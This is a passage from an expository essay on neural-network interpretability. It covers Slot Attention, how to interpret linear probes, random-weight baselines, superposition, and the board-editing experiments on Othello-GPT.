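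1. The component draws a starting vector for each slot at random, all from the same distribution. If the slots started out identical they would remain so, because the same weights process all of them.
2. It computes a key and a value from each input vector and a query from each slot. It then scores each pair by multiplying the matching entries of key and query, adding up the products and dividing by a constant.
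3. It converts the scores into shares. If *M*ᵢⱼ is the score of input vector *i* with slot *j*, the share of that vector that goes to that slot is *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all slots. Each input vector's shares therefore add up to one.
4. For each slot it computes an average of all the values, weighted by the slot's shares.
5. A small trained network combines this average with the slot's previous contents to give the slot's new vector.

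Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. Suppose there are two slots and two patches. Patch 1 has scores of 2 and 0 with the slots, and patch 2 has scores of 0 and 1. Patch 1 is then divided 88% to slot 1 and 12% to slot 2, and patch 2 is divided 27% and 73%. After step 4, slot 1's average is 77% patch 1 and 23% patch 2, and slot 2's is 14% patch 1 and 86% patch 2. The slots' queries in the next round reflect these averages, which usually makes the division sharper.

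Ordinary attention computes similar scores, but each query's shares add up to one across the inputs, so several queries can draw mainly on the same patch. In Slot Attention, a slot that takes more of a patch leaves less for the others. Locatello and colleagues call this competition between the slots.

The division into objects comes from training, not from any rule about objects in these steps. During training, a second network redraws the picture from the slots. It turns each slot separately into a partial picture with a mask, then combines the results. On scenes of up to six simple rendered solids, the masks matched the true objects with a score of 98.8, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A version that replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network and a fixed order of slots scored 60.4. A model trained on scenes of up to six objects also worked well on scenes of up to ten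 when given extra slots.

### Which tests do slots pass?

Slots can pass the duplicates test. Two identical balls produce different input vectors because they are in different places, so each can have its own slot. Colour isn't essential, since a model trained on grey versions of the rendered scenes scored 98.5. On flat shapes, however, the score was 91.3 for coloured shapes and only 69.4 for white shapes on black, perhaps because overlapping white shapes have no visible border.

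A slot does not always hold an object. In one of five training runs on pictures of Tetris-like blocks, the slots divided each picture into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average. A researcher has to check whether a particular slot contains an object, half an object or a strip of background.

The original Slot Attention component cannot pass the persistence test, because it handles only single still pictures. If it processes the next frame of a film with fresh random starting vectors, the ball that was in slot 3 may end up in slot 5. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes two video extensions, SAVi and SAVi++, which encourage consistency over time by also training the model to predict motion or depth. This may work well for objects that change gradually. But Slot Attention matches slots to parts of a picture by their contents,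 so an object that changed all its features at once, like the prince, could easily lose its slot.

The design suits updating. Each round adds information to a slot, and because each slot is a separate vector, another part of a network could change one without altering the rest. Locatello and colleagues tested access more directly by training a small classifier to predict an object's position, shape, material, colour and size from one slot at a time. If it predicts "red" and "square" from the same slot, the two features belong to the same object, as long as the slot holds only one object. The red square and blue circle of scene A would then be easy to tell apart from the red circle and blue square of scene B.

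Other systems use slots to answer questions. *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs* (2025) trained a slot model on videos of colliding shapes, froze it, and gave its slots to a transformer together with the text of a question. Better slots led to somewhat better answers. This shows that later processing can get information about a scene from slots. It is weaker evidence that the transformer gets information about each object from that object's slot, because it receives all the slots at once and can mix them.

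Slot models now often depend on large pretrained encoders. Locatello and colleagues expected their method, which reconstructs pixels, to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. A later model, DINOSAUR, instead learns to reconstruct the patch vectors of a pretrained vision transformer from its slots. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) uses this approach to build slot versions of two such encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A second network then answers questions about pictures from either the original patch vectors or the slots. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) compares pretrained encoders with slot models inside LLaVA, a system that connects an image encoder to a language model.

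Since these slots are computed from the patch vectors, they cannot contain any information about the picture that the patch vectors lack. If slots do better in such a comparison, it must be because of how they arrange the information or because the second network learns more easily from fewer vectors. The number of vectors also strongly affects how much computation the second network performs, which seriously complicates the comparison. If the patch vectors did equally well, this would show that a system can answer questions about objects without slots, but not whether the system had formed object tokens of some other kind along the way.

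### Marcus and the database

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sets a demanding standard for whole systems. He defines a world model as a set of "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some entities in some part of the world. One example is a database of people's addresses and telephone numbers. On this view, a reader of a children's story builds something similar, with a record for each character. Marcus treats an object file as the simplest case.

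Marcus argues that language models have no tokens for individual objects. He says nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores all its information about Mr Thompson, a character in a story, or to the procedure that updates this information as the model processes more text. He cites errors as evidence. For instance, ChatGPT correctly stated that a queen in chess cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game.

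The definition largely agrees with the tests for persistence and updating. It also requires a place where the knowledge is stored, which none of the four tests requires. The errors are only indirect evidence about this requirement, because a database can contain mistakes and a program can misread a correct database. An illegal move is better evidence that the 2025 model failed to keep track of the board than that it lacked a particular format for doing so.

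Marcus does not seem to require a literal database either. The essay describes the Othello research as the only solid result of its kind, and in that research probes recovered the state of the board from the activation vectors of a transformer that had no database. In a footnote, Marcus considers an alternative definition, in which a world model is a function that predicts the next state of something from its current state and an action. Marcus doubts that this would be enough for general intelligence but admits that a broad reading of "state" might cover any sort of model. Some other definitions also do not require separate records. One quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* requires only that representations preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as the system's tasks need.

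A system might still pass all four tests without a separate record for each object. Greff and colleagues similarly argue that a network need not have explicit symbolic structure, as long as it behaves as if it manipulated symbols. They describe designs in which all objects share one set of features and another signal marks which features go together. In one design, neurons that respond to the same object fire in synchrony. Such designs also have trouble with duplicates, because a single neuron for "red" would have to fire in time with the other neurons for two red objects at once. Li and colleagues suggest that a vision transformer might mark which patches belong together without collecting them into a slot.

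The sisters' form shows how the reply could be right. Suppose the form also records their heights as a total of 330 centimetres and a difference of 10. The rule that gives the elder sister's age then gives her height too, 170 centimetres. Because the same rule gives every fact about her, a reader can use it to access those facts, and her height can be updated on its own in the same way as her age. Even if the sisters had the same age and height, the form would still provide two rules, one for each sister.

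## What does a probe's accuracy establish by itself?

A linear probe could learn to read each sister's age off the form, but its accuracy would show only that the form determines the ages, which we already know. A probe's accuracy on a neural network is harder to interpret. The probe may have memorised its labels, or the answer may have been just as easy to get from the raw input. And if a vector has enough varied entries, some weighted sum of them will fit almost any quantity, whether or not the network has learned anything about that quantity.

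### Information that was there from the start

The data processing inequality is the exact form of the rule that processing cannot add information. Let *Y* be a fact about a picture, such as whether it shows a cat, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the network's activations at two successive layers. The network computes *R*₂ from *R*₁ alone, so anyone who knows *R*₁ can work out *R*₂ as well. Knowing *R*₁ therefore leaves at most as much uncertainty about *Y* as knowing *R*₂ does, which means that *I*(*Y*, *R*₁) ≥ *I*(*Y*, *R*₂). *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) gives the inequality for a whole network with input *S* and *n* layers:

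*I*(*Y*, *S*) ≥ *I*(*Y*, *R*₁) ≥ … ≥ *I*(*Y*, *R*ₙ)

A probe that could perform any calculation could decode from the first layer anything that any probe can decode from the last, because it could repeat the calculations of the layers in between. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because the retina's output already contains enough information to identify objects.

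A linear probe cannot repeat the work of later layers, so its accuracy can rise from one layer to the next, as Alain and Bengio found. Such a rise shows that the network has made the information easier for a linear probe to read. High accuracy at a single layer doesn't show this, because the information may already have been easy to read in the input. Kutluozen and colleagues provide a clear example with SVG-World, a set of 20,000 computer-drawn cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals in varying positions. They measured accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Linear probes recovered the positions with an *R*² of 0.88 from the 768-number summary vector of a small DINOv3 model, and 0.995 from the raw pixels of the same pictures, shrunk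 to 32 by 32.

A linear probe on raw pixels, which computes a weighted sum of their values, can locate an object that keeps its colour and moves across a fixed background. If the weights for that colour increase from left to right, the sum rises as the object moves right. The probe can therefore be accurate even though the pixel grid has no separate item for each object.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some prefer the simplest probes, so that they can credit any success to the network, while others want the most powerful probe available because a weak one underestimates how much information is there. Ivanova and colleagues think the choice depends on the question. A powerful probe suits a researcher who only wants to know whether the information is present. Testing whether the next layer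 could use it requires a probe that reads the vector roughly as that layer does, and most layers do more than compute a weighted sum.

### Memorised answers

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained a probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

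| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer was barely better than the linear probe on the real tags, but much better at memorising the random ones. The linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right, so it can memorise a good deal too. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer.

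*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's tag. A probe that memorises well will therefore have low selectivity even if it predicts the real tags from the context that ELMo has added to each word's vector.

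A control is more informative if it targets a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on activation vectors from language models' written reasoning. The probes predict whether transplanting a vector into another run will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. One control gives all vectors from the same point in the reasoning the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those vectors. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so position alone cannot explain their success. The average difference was about 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

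### Networks that have learned nothing

Neither control shows what the network gained from training. Researchers test that with a random-weight baseline, in which they probe the same network before any training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this test on a network that designs drug molecules. Linear probes on the untrained network's vectors for 32,054 molecules scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network's vectors for every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. The network's design and input format were enough to make these properties decodable.

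A probe can be accurate on a network with random weights because it can combine many varied features. Imagine a network whose only input is an object's position, and whose units each compute a weighted sum and set negative results to zero. If the weights are random, a graph of each unit's output against the position is a line with one bend at a random place. A weighted sum of many such lines has many bends, and with enough bends it can closely follow any smooth curve. The units are fixed without regard to that curve, and training the probe then sets how much each unit's output counts in the sum.

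Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version for quantities that equal a weighted average over all the features that random weights could produce. A network with *d* random features has a sample of *d* of these, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. The expected squared error is at most *kK*²*C*²/*d*, where *k* is the number of quantities, *K* limits the size of each feature and *C* measures how complicated the quantities are. Doubling the number of features halves this bound on the error.

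The theorem doesn't specify how many features a real case needs. In a simulation with only two quantities to recover, about 100 random features gave an *R*² of nearly 1. The small DINOv3 model has 768 features, but on SVG-World its random-weight baseline still fell short of the trained network. The size of the gap depended on how the probe was fitted. With a fixed penalty on large probe weights, the baseline reached an *R*² of only 0.33. Random features vary much less than trained ones, so a probe needs large weights to use them, which the penalty discourages. When the researchers instead tested several penalties and chose one for each network, the baseline doubled to 0.66 and the trained network reached 0.91. Training helped most with small animals, whose positions the random network largely lost.

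### How much of the vector is about the objects?

Beating the baseline shows that training made the positions easier to read. It doesn't show that the network organises its vectors around them. Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of some quantities if those quantities account for most of the variation in its vectors:

*f*(*x*) = *Wz*(*x*) + *μ* + *ε*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the activation vector for picture *x*, and *z*(*x*) lists the true quantities, such as the positions, on a standard scale. *W* is a fixed table of weights, *μ* is a constant vector and *ε*(*x*) is the remainder. In a linear world model, the remainder is small. At the other extreme, the network has a large collection of features that mostly concern other things but allow a probe to work out the positions.

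Reverse predictivity measures where a network lies between these extremes. It is the share of the activation vector's variation that is explained by running the probe backwards, to predict the vector from the true positions. Suppose that 12 of a vector's 768 entries record the 12 position coordinates exactly, and the other 756 vary just as much but are unrelated to position. An ordinary probe would score a perfect 1, but the reverse score would be 12/768, or about 0.016.

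Even an ideal network might not reach a reverse score of 1, because weighted sums of 12 coordinates can vary in at most 12 directions. The score cannot exceed the share of the vectors' variation that lies in the 12 directions where they vary most. In one half of SVG-World, this upper limit was 0.61 for the trained network. A related test, spectral concentration, rescales the vectors to vary equally along these 12 directions and measures how much of that variation the positions explain on average.

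The last test changes the visual style of the pictures. SVG-World has two styles, an underwater scene and a Western town, with the same layout of people and animals. The researchers trained a probe on one style and measured how well its predictions on the other correlated with the true positions.

| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary *R*², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
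| Reverse *R*² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse *R*² as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation in the same style (average of patches) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation in the other style (average of patches) | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The trained network does much better than the baseline on every measure, but the positions take up only about a third of the share they could. The transfer result is also weaker than the correlation suggests, because correlation ignores errors of scale. In the new style, the probe's raw predictions on the summary vector were much worse than always guessing the average. After the researchers rescaled them using examples from that style, *R*² was 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

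Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the network is between the two extremes, and they don't expect it to be a linear world model. Its training did not reward it for using its vectors only for a particular list of quantities, and a general-purpose network benefits from representing much else. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models decoded the positions better than smaller ones but had lower reverse scores. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports a similar split in speech models. A probe could recover speech sounds from the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the model's vectors.

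Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests have limits. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen quantities but no other kind of structure. A network that recorded a position faithfully along a curve would score low, and so would one that used directions along which its activations vary little. A high score doesn't establish much either. On pictures of a single simple shape against a plain background, a network with random weights had a reverse score of 0.67 and the trained network had 0.11, because the random network stayed close to the pixels, which the shape's properties largely determine. With a different numerical coding of the same properties, the trained network scored higher than the random one. None of the tests shows whether the network uses the positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that showing this usually requires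 changing the information and observing the downstream effects.

The reverse score is poor evidence of whether a network represents individual objects, because a representation of one person could occupy only a few of 768 directions and account for very little variation. DINOv3's middling scores therefore don't show whether it has object tokens.

### When features overlap

A linear probe can also fail on something that the network does encode linearly. Suppose a network represents each picture as a two-entry vector, adding (1, 1) if the picture contains something red, (2, 0) if it contains something round and (0, 2) if it contains something large. Among pictures with only one of these features, the red picture's vector is halfway between the other two, so any linear probe's score for it is the average of its scores for them. A probe for red that correctly gives the other two negative scores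 must therefore give the red picture a negative score as well. Yet red can always be detected from the vector, because the first entry is odd exactly when something red is present.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which a network adds up a direction for each feature, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can read the features back. Interference can make the features hard to read back. A probe for one feature also responds to any other feature whose direction overlaps with the probe's weights, and many small responses can add up to a large error.

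The number of dimensions a vector needs depends on how many features are possible (*m*) and how many can be present at once (*k*). Leaving out constant factors, some nonlinear method can recover all the features from *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, while linear probes need at least (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) works out an example with a million features, 100 of them present at once. The nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and linear probes about 20,000. A vector with 4,096 entries, like those of the largest DINOv3 model, falls between the two.

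These figures are for the worst case, in which the probes must work for every possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for typical combinations, the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to *k* log *m*. Under Vompa's formula, if 100 features with random directions are present in a vector of 4,096 entries, interference has at most about a 1.2% chance of pushing the reading for an absent feature to half the strength of a fully present one. A researcher who tests one feature would therefore probably see excellent accuracy, but reading all million features at once could still produce thousands of false positives.

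A probe is more likely to fail on new combinations of familiar features. For example, if a probe for red is trained on the toy network using only red round things, with vector (3, 1), and large round things, with vector (2, 2), the rule *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1 classifies both correctly, with scores of 1 and −1. But a large red thing that isn't round has the vector (1, 3) and scores −3, so the probe wrongly classifies it as not red. The probe relies on the absence of "large", which always went with red in training.

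Barin-Pacela and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulations with up to 500 features. On combinations missing from the training data, linear probes were 83% accurate. A method that looks for a small set of features to explain each vector reached 92%, or about 97% when given the true feature directions. On activation vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B, linear probes were 95.6% accurate and the alternative was 95.8% accurate. But those tests did not leave any combinations out of the training data, and the researchers know of no public benchmark for natural language that does. It is therefore still unclear how often linear probes fail this way on real networks. A probe's failure on scenes that combine features in new ways is particularly weak evidence that a feature is missing.

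### Which object does the label name?

These problems arise when probing for any property. Probing for individual objects adds another, because a probe learns whatever distinction its labels make. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the dataset and the definition of the feature. In studies of objects, that definition often names a kind of thing, so the probe may learn to detect the kind without distinguishing one individual from another.

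Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, asked whether nine image networks keep information about different objects apart. They selected 16,288 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined each object. In one set of photographs, the probe had to classify the animal as a cat or dog and the furniture as a bench, chair, couch or bed. The researchers used the outlines to find the patches each object covered, and gave the probe the average of those patches' vectors.

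For BLIP, a network trained to caption images, probes identified the main object's kind from its own patches with 92% accuracy, and the secondary object's kind from its own patches with 81% accuracy. Probes on the summary vector were 91% accurate for the main object but only 66% accurate for the secondary one. In a comparison that used three of the six sets of photographs, probes on the summary vector were 96% accurate for secondary objects that BLIP mentioned in its captions and 79% accurate for those it left out. Information about an object's kind is therefore strongest at the object's own patches, but it also spreads to other patches. Probes identified the main object from the secondary object's patches with 89% accuracy, so a vector from the chair is almost as good a guide to whether there is a cat or a dog as a vector from the animal itself.

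These probes never had to tell one individual from another. Khajuria and colleagues left out photographs with more than one category from the same group, such as a cat and a dog together, and two chairs in one photograph would both be labeled "chair". People had already picked out each object by drawing its outline before the probe received anything. The researchers also caution that a probe may succeed by detecting one or two features that separate a few categories, even if the network leaves out much else about the object.

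SVG-World seems to come closer to testing for individuals, because its labels include the positions of person 0, person 1, person 2 and person 3. A probe for person 2 has to predict that person's position, not the positions of the other three. But each person stays within a fixed lane of the scene and wears the same colour shirt in every picture, while facing direction and skin colour vary at random. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that "identity is given by location", and shirt colour also helps identify each person.

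"Person 2" therefore means only "whoever is in this lane, wearing this shirt". This is a description in Pylyshyn's sense, like "the red square on the left", and a probe can find whoever fits it by using fixed weights for a region or a colour. If two people traded lanes but kept their shirts, the probe's answer would show whether it relied on lane or shirt. If they traded shirts as well, the picture would not show that they had changed places. The high accuracy on SVG-World shows that the network's vectors encode the position of a figure in each lane, but it cannot show that they represent a particular person, because the scenes never contain two people who differ only in identity.

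If objects can appear anywhere, there are no lanes, but the experimenter still has to number the objects. One common-sense rule is to count from left to right, so that "face 1" means the leftmost face. Kutluozen and colleagues used this rule in a separate test with two freely placed faces, where linear probes did far worse. If the two faces pass each other, the label "face 1" moves from one to the other, and a probe that kept following the same face would be marked wrong.

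## Does the network use what the probe finds?

Even if the labels are right and a probe identifies the same face across many pictures without error, the network's later layers might not use that information. To test whether they do, researchers change an activation vector and compare the network's new output with a prediction. They test Harding's condition of use the same way.

### Three ways to change a vector

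A linear probe's weights, *w*, define a direction in the space of activation vectors. Write *h*·*w* for the weighted sum of the vector *h* without the probe's constant, and *w*·*w* for the sum of the squared weights. Researchers can then intervene in three ways:

- Removal subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the direction: *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*)*w*.
- Moving adds a multiple of the direction: *h* + *αw*.
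- Swapping replaces the part along the direction with the same part of another input's vector, *g*: *h* + ((*g*·*w* − *h*·*w*) / *w*·*w*)*w*.

The toy colour probe from the first section had weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −2. The table shows what each intervention does to the red picture from that example, which had the vector (4, 2).

| Intervention | New vector | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
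| None | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Removal | (1.6, 3.2) | −2 |
| Moving, with *α* = −1 | (2, 3) | −1 |
| Swapping with the blue picture (0, 2) | (0.8, 3.6) | −4 |

Simple arithmetic guarantees that all three edits change the probe's answer to "blue", so the test is the network's own output. If the network uses this direction to name colours, swapping should make it output "blue" too, and removal should reduce its accuracy to chance, because every picture then has the same score.

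A careful prediction also includes what should stay the same. Editing the representation of an object's colour shouldn't change the network's output about its shape. If the network represents objects individually, editing the representation of one of two red squares shouldn't change the output about the other.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour.

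Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, with no board, rules or colours. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5 had an error rate of 0.02%.

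Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% for the random-weight baseline. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the baseline.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was skeptical at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the activation vectors might contain only a compressed list of moves, from which a powerful probe could itself compute the board position. The baseline is some evidence against this, since the same kind of probe did badly on a random network, which also preserves information about the moves. But training might have put the list of moves in a form that the probe could decode more easily.

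*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by switching to the labels "mine" and "yours", which are relative to the player whose turn it is. Its linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Mitchell found this much more convincing, because a linear probe is too weak to work out the board from a list of moves.

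The old labels failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* plus a constant has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe can fail to find colour even if it could read both *m* and *t* perfectly. The network doesn't need absolute colours, because the rules are the same for both players.

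Occupied squares are easy to read from the list of moves, so a probe's success at finding them is less interesting. Once the move A4 appears in the list, square A4 stays occupied for the rest of the game. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. A disc's colour is harder to work out, since one move can flip discs in several directions. Even so, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeeded on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

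### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its activation vectors in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the network's top *N* predictions, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

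They also edited boards into positions that no legal game could produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen these positions in training and learned which moves follow them, so this is good evidence that it works out legal moves from the state of the squares.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of a linear probe's direction. Flipping a disc this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that, because the edit is an addition, adding several directions should change several squares.

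Both groups edited several layers in succession. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 and the next layer restored its old colour, but the change lasted once they repeated the edit at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's representation of the board to notes on scratch paper that several layers read and write. It also reports that editing a single layer had some effect.

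### How coherent is the board?

The edits show that the decoded board affects the next move. A separate question is whether the network treats the same board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of this that need no probe. The compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board, samples continuations from the network after one, and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. The distinction test takes two openings that lead to different boards and checks whether the network accepts different continuations.

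The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 for compression. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0.00, although about 95% of its top predictions were legal. The compression test is strict, because a pair of openings fails if even one move in 30 sampled continuations has a probability above 1% after one opening and below 1% after the other. But the championship version also did badly on a more practical test. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games.

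The same work includes an example of a gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99% accuracy, depending on the training data, and almost every turn the networks predicted was possible. But the networks' compression scores were between 0.05 and 0.50, because they often accepted different onward routes for two rides that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination.

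In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when learning something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few labelled games, and had them predict the labels of other games. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1 on this measure, and a transformer without Othello training scored 0.708.

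Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. Some of the boards were wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves, which limits how general the representation is. The result is weaker evidence about the original Othello-GPT, because further training changes a network's weights, while Nanda and colleagues made their edits without changing the weights.

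Another challenge comes from a 2024 project, described by Mitchell, in which students found that Othello-GPT works out the board using many small rules. One neuron, for instance, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The students conjectured that the network combines many such rules instead of following one compact procedure. Mitchell thinks this could make it fragile in new situations, such as a board of a different size. But the conjecture is compatible with the results of the edits, because a network could work out the board with many separate rules and still use the board it produces.

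More recent work suggests that the networks' representation of the board is fairly abstract. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that a linear mapping could closely align the vectors of one with those of another. This is evidence that the models learned similar representations, but not that they used them. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) did test use, in single transformers trained on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Editing the transformer's representation of the variant's board worked nearly as well with probes trained on ordinary Othello as with probes trained on the variant.

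In another of their experiments, both games had the same rules but different names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions had an average similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. The network had apparently learned the same arrangement twice, once for each set of names.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT to argue more broadly that language models have some understanding of the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show that the network represents the board and that this representation plays a role in its predictions. If "understanding" means no more than that, Ng is right about Othello-GPT, but calling the representation a world model adds no evidence.

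### Is a square an individual?

Othello-GPT does well on the four tests for object tokens. Two black discs on different squares have separate directions, so it passes the duplicates test. A disc keeps its place in the representation when it flips, which satisfies persistence. An edit can change one disc without changing the rest, and the predicted moves then depend on that disc's new state, so the model seems to pass the tests for updating and access too.

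But Othello makes these tests easy. A disc never leaves its square, so "the disc on C4" identifies the same disc for the whole game, much as a lane and a shirt colour identify "person 2" in SVG-World. The squares are individuals too, but there are always 64 of them, and 60 have their own word in the network's vocabulary. The network never has to create a separate representation for a new object or track one that moves.

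Chess would be a more demanding test. If two white knights trade places over several moves, the position is the same as before, and a perfect probe for the position would give the same answer. A system with a token for each knight would represent the two cases differently. A network trained on legal moves gains little from keeping such tokens, because the same rules apply to both knights. In 2023, Marcus conjectured that ChatGPT could not reliably explain, mid-game, what had happened to a pawn captured a few moves earlier. Whatever today's models can do, this is the right kind of question for testing whether a model tracks individuals, because the pawn is no longer on any square and its fate can't be read from the current position.

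### Cities on a map

Linear probes can also recover facts about named individuals, such as places and people, from language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places. They trained linear regression probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation vector at the end of each name. For places around the world, the probes reached an *R*² of about 0.91 on the largest model. Similar probes estimated the dates of historical figures and works of art. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites the result, along with Othello-GPT, as support for the view that language models develop internal models of the world.

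Marcus accepted the numbers but replied that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He objected, among other things, that researchers had already produced similar rough maps from word statistics in 2009 and 2017, without a large language model. Word statistics contain some geographic information because texts about Texas tend to mention both Dallas and Austin, and texts about the Great Lakes tend to mention both Chicago and Milwaukee. The older maps show that coordinates can be decoded from a system that does no elaborate processing, but leave open whether a language model does more with the coordinates than a table of word counts could.

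Marcus also pointed out that the published map put many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake no competent person would make. But the map shows the probe's predictions, and the probe must fit thousands of places with one set of weights, so a misplaced city could be the probe's error rather than the network's. Marcus's co-author Ernest Davis noticed that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends meet. This may be due to the probe's labels, as with black and white in Othello.

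Davis's main objection was that the model may not use the positions the probe decodes. If it does, its answer should be wrong in a predictable way when someone asks for the distance between a city the probe misplaces and one it places correctly. Davis was willing to bet heavily that it wouldn't be. An intervention could test the same thing without relying on the probe's mistakes. If the model uses the positions, moving Austin's vector north along the latitude direction should reduce the distance it reports between Austin and Chicago without changing its answer about Austin's population.

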